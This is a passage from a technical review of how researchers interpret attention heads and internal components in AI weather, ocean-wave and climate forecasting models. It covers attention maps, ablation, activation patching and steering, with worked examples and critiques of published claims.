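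It is therefore better to test whether $d_i$ changes with the wind than whether it has the full length. For each place, one can fit

$$d_i = -\beta\,u_i\,\Delta t + c_i$$

over many dates. A head that covers the whole distance has $\beta = 1$, and one of sixteen equal contributors has $\beta \approx 0.06$. A small positive $\beta$ that holds up over many places and dates would be more interesting than a value near one on a single day.

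The constant $c_i$ accounts for displacement caused by a token's position in its window. In Aurora's finest layers, a head that ignored the weather and attended evenly to its whole window would give a token in the easternmost column a mean displacement of 5.5 patches to the west, the same as expected for a 20-metre-per-second westerly. A token in the westernmost column would get 5.5 patches to the east. Comparing days at the same location removes this error, but a single arrow on a map would still contain it.

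The test can also miss heads that take part in advection. A standard way to compute the temperature change due to a westerly wind is $-u\,(T_{\text{east}} - T_{\text{west}})/2\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is the distance between neighbouring patches. Attention weights are never negative, but one head could add the western temperature while another subtracts the eastern one through its output matrix. The second head would fail the test because it attends downwind. Weather systems also travel as waves and don't always move with the local wind, so a head that follows a storm might attend in some other direction.

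CLARA's attention favours the upwind point by design, and removing that preference made forecasts for the 96 stations 0.6–1.6% worse at leads of 1 to 12 hours. Yi and Seo then retrained the model with the wind set to zero in the term that creates the preference, so that it favoured nearby stations regardless of wind direction. The score changed by less than 0.4%, and on a denser network the 12-hour forecast was slightly better without the wind. Most of the benefit seems to have come from favouring nearby stations. An upwind pattern in a larger model could also have little to do with the wind, even if the head passes.

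## What have attention maps in weather and climate models shown?

In 2023, Lessig and colleagues published an early set of attention maps from AtmoRep, for a large wave travelling through the atmosphere and for Hurricane Katrina. They called the maps "well aligned with physically relevant features" and believed that nobody had established this before in Earth system science. Researchers who published a rainfall model in 2026 made a different kind of claim, that some heads in a network deal with intense rain while others deal with its surroundings. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it sounds, largely because of how the researchers made the maps and chose the heads.

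### A wave and a hurricane in AtmoRep

Both AtmoRep examples show vorticity, and both come from the last of ten layers in the decoder, the half of the network that produces the output. The wave example is at about 546 hPa, roughly the middle of the atmosphere by mass, and its maps show the wave over several time steps. The hurricane example shows one moment on 26 August 2005, close to the surface, with a separate map for each of 16 heads.

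It is unclear how many heads the wave maps represent. The figure's caption describes a single fixed head, but the supplement describes an average over all heads in the last decoder layer. If the supplement is right, the maps can't show that any particular head follows the wave.

The hurricane maps show the heads separately, but the heads are probably of two types. Lessig and colleagues list eight self-attention heads and eight cross-attention heads in the decoder, which would account for the 16 maps. In self-attention, the decoder's tokens attend to each other, while the cross-attention heads take their keys and values from the encoder.

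### What the average over keys means

According to the caption, both plots show attention "averaged over all keys". This is puzzling at first. Softmax weights averaged over the keys are the same everywhere, so the maps would be blank. The supplement provides an explanation, since it defines an attention map as the raw scores $QK^{\top}$, before the softmax. For receiving token $i$, the average is then

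$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar k ,$$

where $\bar k$ is the mean of all the keys. This does vary from place to place. Unfortunately, it is also the one part of the scores that has no effect on the attention weights. The softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, and $m_i$ is such a constant.

In the Ireland example, the four raw scores were 3, 6, 2 and 0, so Ireland's value on a map of this kind would be 2.75. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to all four keys raises each of Ireland's scores by 2 and its map value to 4.75, but 71% of Ireland's attention still goes to the Atlantic.

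If the caption and the supplement are both accurate, then, the AtmoRep maps don't show where the heads get their information, or which places receive the most attention. Lessig and colleagues describe an attention map as a direct measure of how much information from one token goes into updating another. That description fits the weights after the softmax much better than the raw scores. What the maps show is how closely each place's query points in the direction of the average key. (AtmoRep normalises its queries and keys, so the lengths of the vectors should matter little.)

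A hurricane that stands out on such a map still shows that the network represents it differently from its surroundings. This is unsurprising so late in the decoder, because linear layers turn the tokens into maps of vorticity straight after the last layer. The tokens must by then contain vorticity in a form that is easy to read, so many directions in their internal space would probably give a map that resembles the vorticity field, whether or not attention was involved.

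The caption might be imprecise, and the average might be over the receiving tokens instead. The map would then show $\bar q \cdot k_j$, each place's average score as a source, which does influence the weights. The supplement makes this reading less likely because it agrees with the caption, describing plots made by fixing one token "that is attended to" or by averaging.

Even under the more favourable reading, the cross-attention heads could resemble the weather for a trivial reason. AtmoRep connects its encoder and decoder like a U-Net, where the last decoder layer normally connects to the first encoder layer. The keys would then come from barely processed tokens that still closely follow the input vorticity. The plotting code would show which average Lessig and colleagues used, and they planned to release it when a journal accepted the paper.

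### What the two examples leave untested

In the wave example, AtmoRep was making a forecast, so the input for the last two time steps was blank. If the wave continues in the attention maps for those steps, the pattern can't be copied from the vorticity at those times, and the tokens must contain the model's own estimate of where the wave went. This would be evidence that the network makes a forecast internally, but it wouldn't show which head produces it. A reader might mistake a wave that stayed at its last visible position for one that kept moving. Comparing the maps with the wave's true position at each step would distinguish the two.

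The alignment appears to have been judged by eye. Neither the caption nor the supplement's section on attention maps gives a correlation, an overlap score or a comparison with other dates. The maps are also coarse. With the training layout of 6 by 12 tokens per level, each would have 72 values, and a hurricane fills only a few of them.

Looking through 16 heads makes a chance match more likely. Suppose that the storm covers four of the 72 tokens and that each head's brightest token falls at random, independently of the others. The probability that at least one head peaks on the storm is

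$$1 - \left(\tfrac{68}{72}\right)^{16} \approx 0.60 .$$

Real heads are neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much evidence a single bright spot provides. A match in most of the 16 heads would be much less likely to occur by chance, but it would also suggest that the heads share a general response to strong vorticity.

Katrina falls within AtmoRep's training period of 1980 to 2017, so the example doesn't test the maps on a storm outside that period. An equally prominent patch of vorticity that was not a hurricane would have been a useful comparison.

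The most informative heads in AtmoRep may be ones that neither example includes. The published maps come from the vorticity decoder, where vorticity tokens attend only to other vorticity tokens. The heads that connect different physical fields are all in the encoder, two for each connected field. In one version of the model, humidity tokens can attend to both wind components, vertical velocity, temperature and rainfall. A map from a head that connects humidity to wind would show where the humidity forecast gets its wind information, which is much closer to describing moisture transport than the published maps are.

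### Strong and weak heads in a rainfall model

Wen, Filippi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Attention Response for Reliable Precipitation Nowcasting*, examine attention heads in a model for nowcasting, which means forecasting the next few hours, here from radar images of rain. The model, HARECast, takes five radar images spanning 25 minutes and predicts the next 100 minutes. One of its two datasets covers storms over the United States in squares 384 km wide. A second version of the model also uses satellite images and forecasts three hours ahead. An encoder with attention heads condenses the images, and a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, turns the result into a forecast.

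The heads in question are in the encoder, and Wen and colleagues sort them by what they call energy. For input $i$ and head $m$, it is

$$e_{i,m} = \lVert A_{i,m} V_{i,m} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squares of all the numbers the head produces from its attention weights $A$ and values $V$. They average this over a batch of training inputs, eight in their preferred setting, and form three groups. The head with the highest energy is a group of its own. Heads with less than 75% of the mean energy across all heads make up the weak group, and the rest make up an intermediate group. With four heads whose energies are 10, 5, 4 and 1, for example, the mean is 5 and the cutoff is 3.75. The first head is the strong one, the next two are intermediate and the last is weak.

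This rule does not refer to rain or location. The groups can also change from batch to batch, so "the strong head" may not be the same head throughout. There is always exactly one strong head, even if the next strongest is almost as strong.

Wen and colleagues then plot attention maps for the strong and intermediate groups, but not for the weak group. The strong maps are sharp, with a few bright spots where the rain is most intense, while the intermediate ones are smooth and diffuse. They conclude that strong heads capture rain cores and abrupt transitions and that intermediate heads supply context. As in AtmoRep, they judge the match by eye. The caption refers to a single input and omits the layer and the method used to turn a table of weights into a map.

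Part of the contrast may come from how they choose the groups. A head that spreads its attention widely averages many value vectors, and those that point in different directions partly cancel. With the four values from the Ireland example, perfectly even attention gives (0.75, 1) and an energy of 1.56, while putting all the attention on the Atlantic gives (3, 0) and an energy of 9. A head that concentrates on places with large values will therefore tend to have the highest energy. If values are larger where it rains harder, as seems plausible, selecting the highest-energy head will often select one that focuses on heavy rain. Its map would look like a rain-core detector even if the heads had no lasting, distinct roles.

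A fairer test would select the head by energy on one set of storms and draw its attention maps on another. If the head consistently attended to the rain cores in the second set, the claim would be much stronger.

### What the grouping gains in forecast skill

HARECast uses the groups in training. Wen and colleagues noticed that in an earlier model, PiMMNet, the energies varied more from input to input in batches the model forecast poorly. They therefore added a penalty that applies when a group's energy for a difficult input is below that group's average for the batch. To test whether grouping helps, they trained one version with a single target shared by all heads and another with no penalty.

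They measure skill mainly by the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of hits (correctly forecast rainy pixels) divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. A perfect forecast scores 1. The mean in the table is the average CSI over several rain-intensity thresholds, and "heaviest" is the CSI at the highest threshold.

| Training | Radar, mean CSI | Radar, heaviest | Radar and satellite, mean CSI | Radar and satellite, heaviest |
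|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty by group | 0.344 | 0.098 | 0.254 | 0.053 |
| One target for all heads | 0.318 | 0.070 | 0.239 | 0.044 |
| No penalty | 0.315 | 0.051 | 0.221 | 0.037 |

With radar alone, the shared penalty adds only 0.003 to the mean score and grouping adds another 0.026. Without grouping, HARECast would score below three of the rival models, PercpCast (0.320), AlphaPre (0.326) and DuoCast (0.338). With satellite images, the two steps contribute about equally. Grouping clearly helps in these experiments, and its relative benefit is largest for heavy rain.

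But the gain doesn't depend on the rain-core interpretation being correct. Whatever the heads attend to, those that differ greatly in energy may need different targets, since one strong head can dominate an average over all of them. Retraining with heads assigned at random to groups of the same sizes would distinguish these explanations, but Wen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. When they changed the cutoff from 75%, the mean score fell to 0.335 at 50% and 0.326 at 90%, so it seems to matter which heads count as weak. However, each figure is a single score, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

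The penalty also makes these heads harder to compare with those in other models. It acts on the groups throughout training, so it could help create the differences between strong and intermediate heads that appear in the maps. Heads in a nowcasting model trained without the penalty may not divide in the same way.

Wen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for steadying the energy, too. A forecast's mean squared error can't be smaller than the squared difference between its own spread and the spread of the observations:

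$$\mathrm{MSE} \ge \left(\sigma_{\text{forecast}} - \sigma_{\text{observed}}\right)^2 .$$

If the heads' outputs vary too much between inputs, the forecasts may also vary too much, which would raise the minimum error. This argument assumes that forecasts vary more than the observations. Blurred forecasts would normally vary less, and the paper itself criticizes several rival models for blurring at longer lead times. Some of the variation in energy is presumably also physical, because a violent storm and drizzle should produce different responses.

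In one experiment, they went beyond correlation by perturbing the heads' energy while keeping the inputs and trained weights fixed. The mean CSI fell from 0.344 to 0.323, and the CSI for the heaviest rain fell from 0.098 to 0.069. The forecasts evidently depend on the size of the heads' outputs, but disturbing almost any working part of an encoder would make forecasts worse, and the result isn't broken down by group. Evidence for a rain-core head would require disturbing that head alone and finding that the forecast loses its rain cores but keeps the lighter rain around them.

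### El Niño models

Attention maps had appeared in Earth science before AtmoRep's. *Spatiotemporal neural network with attention mechanism for El Niño forecasts* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) showed them for three El Niño and three La Niña events, the warm and cold phases of a recurring climate pattern in the tropical Pacific. Its network, STANet, predicts an index of sea surface temperature there. The attention in STANet is a trainable module that works with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, so STANet has no transformer-style attention heads. The AtmoRep supplement claims novelty only among large transformers in Earth system science, so STANet doesn't contradict it.

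Several later El Niño models contain transformers, but the main evidence for their physical interpretation comes from methods other than attention maps. *Tropical basin interactions reduce spring predictability barrier of ENSO in a deep learning model* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) removed whole oceans from the input of its transformer, GL-Geoformer. With all three tropical oceans, the model's forecasts stayed useful (a correlation of at least 0.5 with the observed index) for 17 months. This fell to 15 months without the Atlantic, 12 without the Indian Ocean, and 11 without both.

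These results are good evidence that the model uses information from outside the Pacific. They would also be a valuable check on an attention map, since there would be reason to distrust one that suggested the Atlantic mattered more than the Indian Ocean at long lead times. But the experiments can't identify which heads carry the information. The same is true of the analysis in *ResoNet* (2023), which combines a transformer with a convolutional network and applies integrated gradients, an attribution method, to ten El Niño years. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) uses a sensitivity analysis of the inputs. Prapas and colleagues do use attention to interpret the TeleViT wildfire model, but they average it across heads first.

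### The large global models

*Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather* (To, Quinting and colleagues, 2024) studied the model's components, including three-dimensional attention and the Earth-specific position bias. Research on how a model's design affects its skill can show that a component is valuable or dispensable without showing what a particular trained head does with it.

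Work on individual heads in global models seems to be mostly at the planning stage. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers have not yet applied mechanistic interpretability extensively to such models. *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (2026) suggests that future work look for the heads and neurons responsible for a given behaviour, for example to find out whether a forecast of an extreme event depends on a few components or on many, but it reports no results from such a search. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws on earlier work on language models and treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that still need a test such as ablation.

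### How many events support each claim

The published claims fall into a few types, and the number of events behind each is small.

| Claimed pattern | Model | Whose attention the map shows | Events shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a travelling wave | AtmoRep | one head, or an average over heads | 1 wave, several time steps |
| Highlights a hurricane | AtmoRep | 16 separate heads | 1 storm, one time |
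| Focuses on rain cores | HARECast | the strongest head | 1 input |
| Takes in the wider context | HARECast | intermediate heads | the same input |
| Highlights regions during El Niño and La Niña | STANet | an attention module without transformer heads | 6 events |

None of the transformer examples includes a quantitative measure of how well the attention map matches the weather. None involves a head that attends upwind or one that connects distant regions, the functions a meteorologist would probably look for first. Lessig and colleagues also claim less about AtmoRep than readers might infer from the table, since they don't assign a role to any of the 16 heads.

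ERA5 covers decades of hurricanes, so a researcher with AtmoRep's trained weights could test more events by computing how much of each head's post-softmax attention falls inside each hurricane. If a head ranked near the top for Katrina but not for other hurricanes, it should not be called a hurricane head.

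## What would show that a head carries out a physical process?

A head that attended strongly to every hurricane in ERA5 might still contribute nothing to the hurricanes in the forecast, even though "hurricane head" would fairly describe its attention map. Researchers have not agreed on what evidence would show that a head carries out a physical process, and some possible standards are much stricter than others. The table ranks five of them, using the example of a head that supposedly brings in humidity from upwind.

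| Evidence | What it would look like for this head | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The map resembles a physical field | Attention lies upwind on a chosen day | The head may always attend west, whatever the wind |
| The match holds on unseen dates and beats a baseline | Attention follows each day's wind more closely than the average wind | The head may move something other than humidity |
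| The head moves the right quantity | Its output follows the humidity at the source | Later layers may ignore or cancel the output |
| Intervening on the head changes the forecast as the process predicts | Without the head, humidity is wrong where the wind blows across a humidity gradient | The effect may occur in only one kind of weather |
| The effect holds across seasons and regions | In the trade winds, the head brings in humidity from the east | The head may do other jobs too |

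The AtmoRep and HARECast maps are evidence of resemblance only.

A baseline matters because the atmosphere looks much the same from one January to the next. Suppose a head's attention maps have an average correlation of 0.60 with the humidity field of the same day. If their correlation with the humidity of the same calendar day in other years is 0.52, most of the match comes from geography and season, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect the day's weather.

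One way to check what the head moves is to hold the attention pattern fixed, change a single quantity at the source and measure how the head's output changes. In the Ireland example, the Atlantic patch had a value of (3, 0) and received 71% of Ireland's attention. Suppose an extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air over the Atlantic changes this value to (3.4, 0). The first component of the head's output for Ireland then rises by 0.71 × 0.4, or about 0.28. But if a degree of warming at unchanged humidity has the same effect, the head moves a mix of warmth and moisture, and "moisture transport" is too narrow a description.

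Testing a head across regions is a severe check because weather patterns differ between them. A head that always attends mostly to points to the west could do well in every test over Europe, where the prevailing winds are westerly, and fail in the trade winds, which blow from the east. Cyclones also spin in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

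Language researchers debated years earlier whether attention weights explain a model's output. Early studies of transformers plotted the weights and found heads that seemed to link verbs to their objects, or pronouns to the people they referred to. Many readers took these weights as an explanation of the model's output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions, so a model's actual weights were not the only ones that could explain its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that a model may well depend on the weights it has, even if others would have produced the same predictions.

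*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a human expert, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the model. An attention map that highlights Hurricane Katrina is plausible to a meteorologist, but it could still be unfaithful.

Both 2019 papers dealt mainly with recurrent networks that had a single attention module, so their results don't transfer directly to a transformer with over a hundred heads. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations still applies, and the review gives several examples to support its case for intervening on heads. One method finds heads in language models that specialise in a subject. Removing the heads associated with countries made answers to geography questions worse but left other subjects intact.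 In another experiment, suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34–51%, far more than suppressing randomly chosen heads. Showing that a head in a weather model carries out a physical process likewise requires a selective effect and a comparison with random heads.

The review also describes limits to this approach. Removing a head mainly tests whether the model needs it, not whether the head is sufficient for the task. A head can also serve several functions, and removing it may disturb all of them. Different performance scores can also rank the same heads differently. For a weather model, it would therefore be wise to choose a score based on the claimed process before running the test. For example, global average temperature error would be a poor test of whether a head moves humidity.

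### Removing a head from a trained model

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero and runs the rest of the network as usual. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which is less likely to produce internal values that never occur in normal operation.

The effect of mean ablation in a weather model depends heavily on which average replaces the head's output. An average over all places and dates removes the head's usual contribution at a location along with its response to the weather, but an average for the same place, month and hour keeps the usual contribution. In the Ireland example, the head's output was (2.07, 0.39). If its July average there is (1.60, 0.45), zero ablation removes the whole output, while mean ablation with that average removes only the difference of (0.47, −0.06). Mean ablation with a local average suits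 the claim that a head responds to the day's weather. Zero ablation also tests for effects such as a fixed correction over mountains.

For a head that supposedly brings in humidity, physics predicts what should go wrong without it. Suppose that the air gets moister towards the east by 2 grams per kilogram every 1,000 km, and a westerly wind of 20 metres per second blows for six hours. Humidity $q$ at a fixed place then changes by

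$$\Delta q = -u\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\,\Delta t = -20 \times \frac{2}{10^{6}} \times 21{,}600 \approx -0.86 \text{ g/kg}.$$

If the head accounts for a sixteenth of this effect, removing it should make the forecast about 0.05 g/kg too moist. With an easterly wind of the same strength, removing it should make the forecast 0.05 g/kg too dry, and on a calm day it should make no difference. These errors would be too small to detect on any one day, so the test needs many dates. But an error that changes sign with the wind direction and grows with both the wind speed and the humidity gradient would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A general rise in forecast error would be much weaker evidence.

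In Aurora, removing one head also strengthens the others, because the model rescales the output of each attention layer. Suppose one head's output has length 8 and the other heads' combined output, at right angles to it, has length 6, so the total has length 10. If the model scales the total to length 1, the other heads contribute 0.6. When the first head is removed, the model scales the other heads' output to length 1, so their contribution grows by two-thirds. Some of the damage to the forecast would then come from this increase. Reusing the scaling factor from the intact run avoids this.

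Removing a head also changes where later heads attend, since their queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier layers. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe a method that prevents this change, called pattern-preserving ablation. They run the intact model once and record all its attention weights, then run it again without the head while forcing every other head to use the recorded weights. Later heads still receive altered values, but they attend to the same places as before. Comparing this with an ordinary ablation would show how much of a head's effect comes from redirecting other heads. In the language models Aoyama and Wilcox studied, the two ablations gave similar results.

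To test an attention map, a researcher can keep the head's values and replace only its pattern. Even weights are the simplest replacement, but the head's average pattern at that place and season is better for most purposes. If the forecast barely changes, the model doesn't depend on the map's daily variation, however closely that variation follows the wind. This seems to be the most direct test of the maps in AtmoRep and HARECast, and it requires no assumption about what the values contain.

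Aoyama and Wilcox's results are also a reason not to treat a good pattern score as a substitute for intervention. They scored each head on how closely its pattern matched a known function, such as copying earlier text or linking grammatically related words. They then removed the heads one at a time and measured how well the model's word probabilities still predicted human reading times. In one small model with 48 heads, the copying score correlated at 0.7 with the effect of removal. But this was one of 200 combinations of model, training stage, reading dataset and score. More than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and the correlations tended to have opposite signs in the two families of models.

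They also report that no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is odd, since the usual formula gives a correlation of 0.7 over 48 heads a p-value of roughly 3 in 100 million. The inconsistent signs are a better reason for doubt. The experiment measured the fit to reading times, not copying or grammar, so the heads may still do what their patterns suggest. Even so, publishing only the first scatter plot would have been misleading, and publishing an attention map of a single storm carries the same risk.

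### Patching one run into another

Ablation shows what happens without a head, while activation patching can show which effects the head's output is enough to cause. To patch an activation, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an internal value from one run, and inserts it at the same position in the other.

For a cyclone, one run starts from the real atmosphere and the other from the same atmosphere with the cyclone taken out. In an invented example, the clean run forecasts a central pressure of 970 hPa, and the run without the cyclone forecasts 1,000 hPa at the same place. The researcher repeats the second run but inserts one head's output from the clean run, and the forecast falls to 991 hPa. The recovery fraction is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

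$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{without}}} = \frac{991 - 1000}{970 - 1000} = 0.3 .$$

The head's output alone therefore restores 9 of the 30 hPa, a recovery of 0.3. The fractions for different heads need not add up to one, so this doesn't mean the head is responsible for 30% of the cyclone. Two heads that each recover 0.3 might recover 0.9 together if later layers need both, or still only 0.3 if they carry the same information. The fraction also becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ. With forecasts of 998 and 1,000 hPa, a stray change of 1 hPa would count as a recovery of 0.5.

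Patching in the opposite direction measures how much the clean run depends on the head. If the researcher inserts the head's output from the run without the cyclone into the clean run, the pressure might rise only from 970 to 973 hPa, a loss of 0.1. This loss can be smaller than the 0.3 recovery because other heads may supply the same information in the clean run. Both numbers are worth reporting, along with the recovery for other heads in the same layer, because 0.3 is unremarkable if a typical head recovers 0.25.

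A recovery of 0.3 also does not identify the process. A head that only passes on the location of low pressure could score as well as one that brings in the moist air that feeds the storm. Telling them apart requires more specific inputs. For example, a run with the same winds and pressures but drier surroundings should make a difference only to a head that brings in moisture.

Removing the cyclone from the input means removing both its low pressure and its circling winds. The two are closely coupled in the real atmosphere, so filling in only the low pressure would create a state that never occurs. Aurora and AIFS take two successive states as input, so the cyclone has to be removed from both. Comparing two real dates, one with a cyclone and one without, avoids these problems, but then the rest of the weather differs too.

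### States the model never visits

Even with realistic inputs, patching combines internal values that may never have occurred together, like Monday's winds with Thursday's pressures. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that a network's natural internal states for some type of input fill a disc of radius $r$. Copying the first coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ into the state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its normal range. They prove that with enough such swaps this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

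They also measured the problem for three common types of intervention on language models. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. The methods can still be valid, because some departures are harmless. If a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and the rest of the computation is unchanged.

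Other departures can produce convincing but false evidence. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network in which a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A get their score from one of two units, while a third unit stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5. The whole increase comes from the third unit, so it only appears to prove that the added direction carries the class. If the researcher first moves the altered state to the nearest point in the range of natural class A states, the score stays at zero. Similarly, ablating a head in a weather model might make a cyclone disappear because the strange internal state set off a response somewhere else, even if the head had nothing to do with cyclones.

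An intervention can also look harmless in one context and alter the output in another. Checking every context isn't feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in a range of them and reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones. For weather models, this is another reason to repeat an ablation across seasons and regions, since a head that seems dispensable in January could matter during the monsoon.

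Proposed remedies include moving altered states back towards natural ones and checking for units that become active only under the intervention. Grant and colleagues also tested a training penalty for methods that search for the direction encoding a given variable. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. On a synthetic task, it reduced the distance to natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had their intended effect more than 99% of the time. It also helped directions found on one set of classes work on another. But they acknowledge that smaller departures may still cause hidden responses, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

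An easy precaution when ablating a head in a weather model is to replace its output with the one it produced for another real date, at the same place and time of year. The network has then produced that output before, though perhaps never alongside the other heads' current outputs. It also helps to measure the effect after a single six-hour step, because in a longer forecast the model takes its own altered output as input and can drift further from the weather in its training data at every step.

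### The nearest test: groups of features in an ocean-wave model

Searches found no published ablation of individual attention heads in a large global forecasting model. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. The version of AIFS for long forecasts has 128 heads, so removing each one in turn for a single six-hour forecast step on 100 dates would take 12,800 steps. At one second per step, that is less than four hours of computing.

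The closest published experiment concerns ocean waves. In *A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules*, a preprint from January 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed parts of their own model, OceanCastNet. It predicts the height, period and direction of waves six hours ahead from two earlier wave states and three wind fields, including the wind at the forecast time. Conventional wave models compute these quantities from separate physical terms, such as energy gained from the wind, energy lost to breaking waves, and the movement of waves across the ocean. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned to divide the calculation in a similar way.

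OceanCastNet mixes information between places with a Fourier transform instead of attention heads. The transform rewrites each map as a sum of waves of different lengths. Each patch of ocean has a vector of 768 numbers, divided into eight groups of 96. In each of the model's 12 blocks, the Fourier step processes the groups separately, and a small network then mixes them. To remove a group, Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in all 12 blocks. They examined average outputs over 146 samples from 2020 and the statistics of 32 ten-day forecasts. They report removals for four of the eight groups.

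| Group | Proposed role | Ten-day forecasts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | propagation and climatology | most waves are about 1 m high, and long swell largely disappears |
| 3 | wind input | waves above 4 m disappear, and the most common period falls from 8–10 s to 6–8 s |
| 1 | dissipation | waves are higher, and the most common period rises to 12 s or more |
| 5 | coupling between swell and local waves | periods above 10 s disappear, with little change in height or direction |

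A further test of the wind-input group imposed the same wind over the whole ocean, at speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. Below about 7.5 metres per second, the group's contribution to wave height was near zero or negative. Above that, it rose steeply to over 35%. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it compares a component's response with a physical cause over a wide range. But real wind is never uniform over the whole ocean, let alone at 30 metres per second, so these inputs were probably very unlike the network's training data. The figure for this test shows no curves for the other groups, so readers can't tell how unusual this response is.

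The effects on wave period fit the wind-input interpretation less well. Swell, which has travelled away from the storm that created it, generally has a longer period than waves the local wind is still building. Zhang and colleagues associate swell with periods above 8 seconds. If removing the group left only the swell, as they suggest, the remaining waves should have long periods. Instead, the most common period fell to 6–8 seconds.

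"Dissipation" is also hard to distinguish from a fixed reduction in the output. Without Group 1, waves were higher at all five wind speeds tested, and Zhang and colleagues describe the group as a constant brake, although their abstract calls it "state-dependent". Energy loss in real seas depends strongly on the waves themselves, so a constant effect might be only a fixed reduction. For propagation, keeping only Group 4 produced a static map of typical conditions. Averaging over 146 samples blurs out any moving swell, so the result can't show whether the group moves it. A better test would follow a single swell across the Pacific with and without the group.

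The experiment's largest gap is the lack of a control. Removing any 96 of 768 numbers from every block could plausibly flatten the highest waves, and only a comparison with random sets of 96 would show whether Group 3 is special. Zhang and colleagues also used only zero ablation, the type most likely to create unnatural states, and they mixed up Groups 1 and 4 in two figure captions. The effects differ enough between groups to suggest some specialisation, but the evidence doesn't justify the physical names. Other researchers could add the missing controls, since the model's weights and the analysis code are public.

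### Steering Aurora

Steering is an intervention that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction instead of removing them. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) applied it to Aurora in *Guiding the Forecast*, presented at the EGU General Assembly in May. Aurora tracks tropical cyclones well but forecasts winds that are too weak, which they attribute to the reanalysis data it learned from. They identified internal features associated with wind intensity and shifted them during the forecast, without changing the trained weights. They report that this significantly reduced wind errors relative to observed storms and left the accuracy of the tracks intact.

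Their conference abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify the layers or heads involved. If the result is confirmed, it will show that Aurora's internal values contain a direction that controls cyclone winds, which is more than an attention map can show. It won't show which component computes the wind, because a direction in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many heads and of the small networks between them. The same limit applies to experiments that steer cyclones in GraphCast, which has no comparable heads.

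Central pressure would be a good physical check, because stronger winds in a real cyclone come with lower central pressure. If steering strengthens the winds and the central pressure falls accordingly, the intervention has probably changed the model's internal representation of the storm. If the pressure stays the same, the intervention may have done little more than adjust the wind forecast, which a simple correction to the output could also do.

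### Retraining without a component

Model builders also use "ablation" to mean leaving out part of an architecture and retraining the model. Like the research on Pangu-Weather's design, this can't show what a particular head has learned, because the other parts can learn to do the missing part's work during retraining. When a component is removed from a trained model without retraining, the other parts can't adjust, so a component can be vital to the trained model even if the design doesn't need it.

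TelePiT is an example with attention. Lyu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Physics-Informed Teleconnection-Aware Transformer for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting*, built it to predict average conditions three to six weeks ahead. To represent teleconnections, it adds an extra term to every attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \lambda\,\frac{q_{\text{tel}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

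The vector $q_{\text{tel}}$ comes from a learned mixture of patterns that depends on the state of the whole atmosphere. A version of the model without this mechanism had a larger error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, a standard measure of large-scale flow. Lyu and colleagues write that the mechanism becomes more valuable at longer lead times, but the error in this variable was 5.5% larger in both weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6.

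The mechanism evidently helps, but it probably doesn't represent teleconnections. The extra term contains $k_j$ but not $q_i$, so it pushes every receiving token towards the same sources and can't single out a link between two particular regions. TelePiT also averages each latitude band over all longitudes before attention. Its tokens therefore can't distinguish the Indian Ocean from the Atlantic at the same latitude, even though Lyu and colleagues cite links from the Indian Ocean to remote regions as an example of what the attention could emphasise. The improvement might come from giving the attention scores any information about the global state.

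PARADIS, the forecasting model in *Learning to Advect*, has no attention heads but separates physical roles more strictly. One operator moves features along learned trajectories (advection), another mixes neighbouring points (diffusion), and a third combines variables at a single point (reaction). Its developers retrained a one-degree version without each operator in turn. Leaving out advection increased forecast errors far more than leaving out either of the others. Network size doesn't explain this, since the version without advection had 40.1 million parameters and the much more accurate one without reaction had 32.4 million. But the advection operator is also the part of the model designed to carry information over long distances. Replacing it with attention layers of similar size would show whether the model needs advection in particular or just some way to carry information that far.

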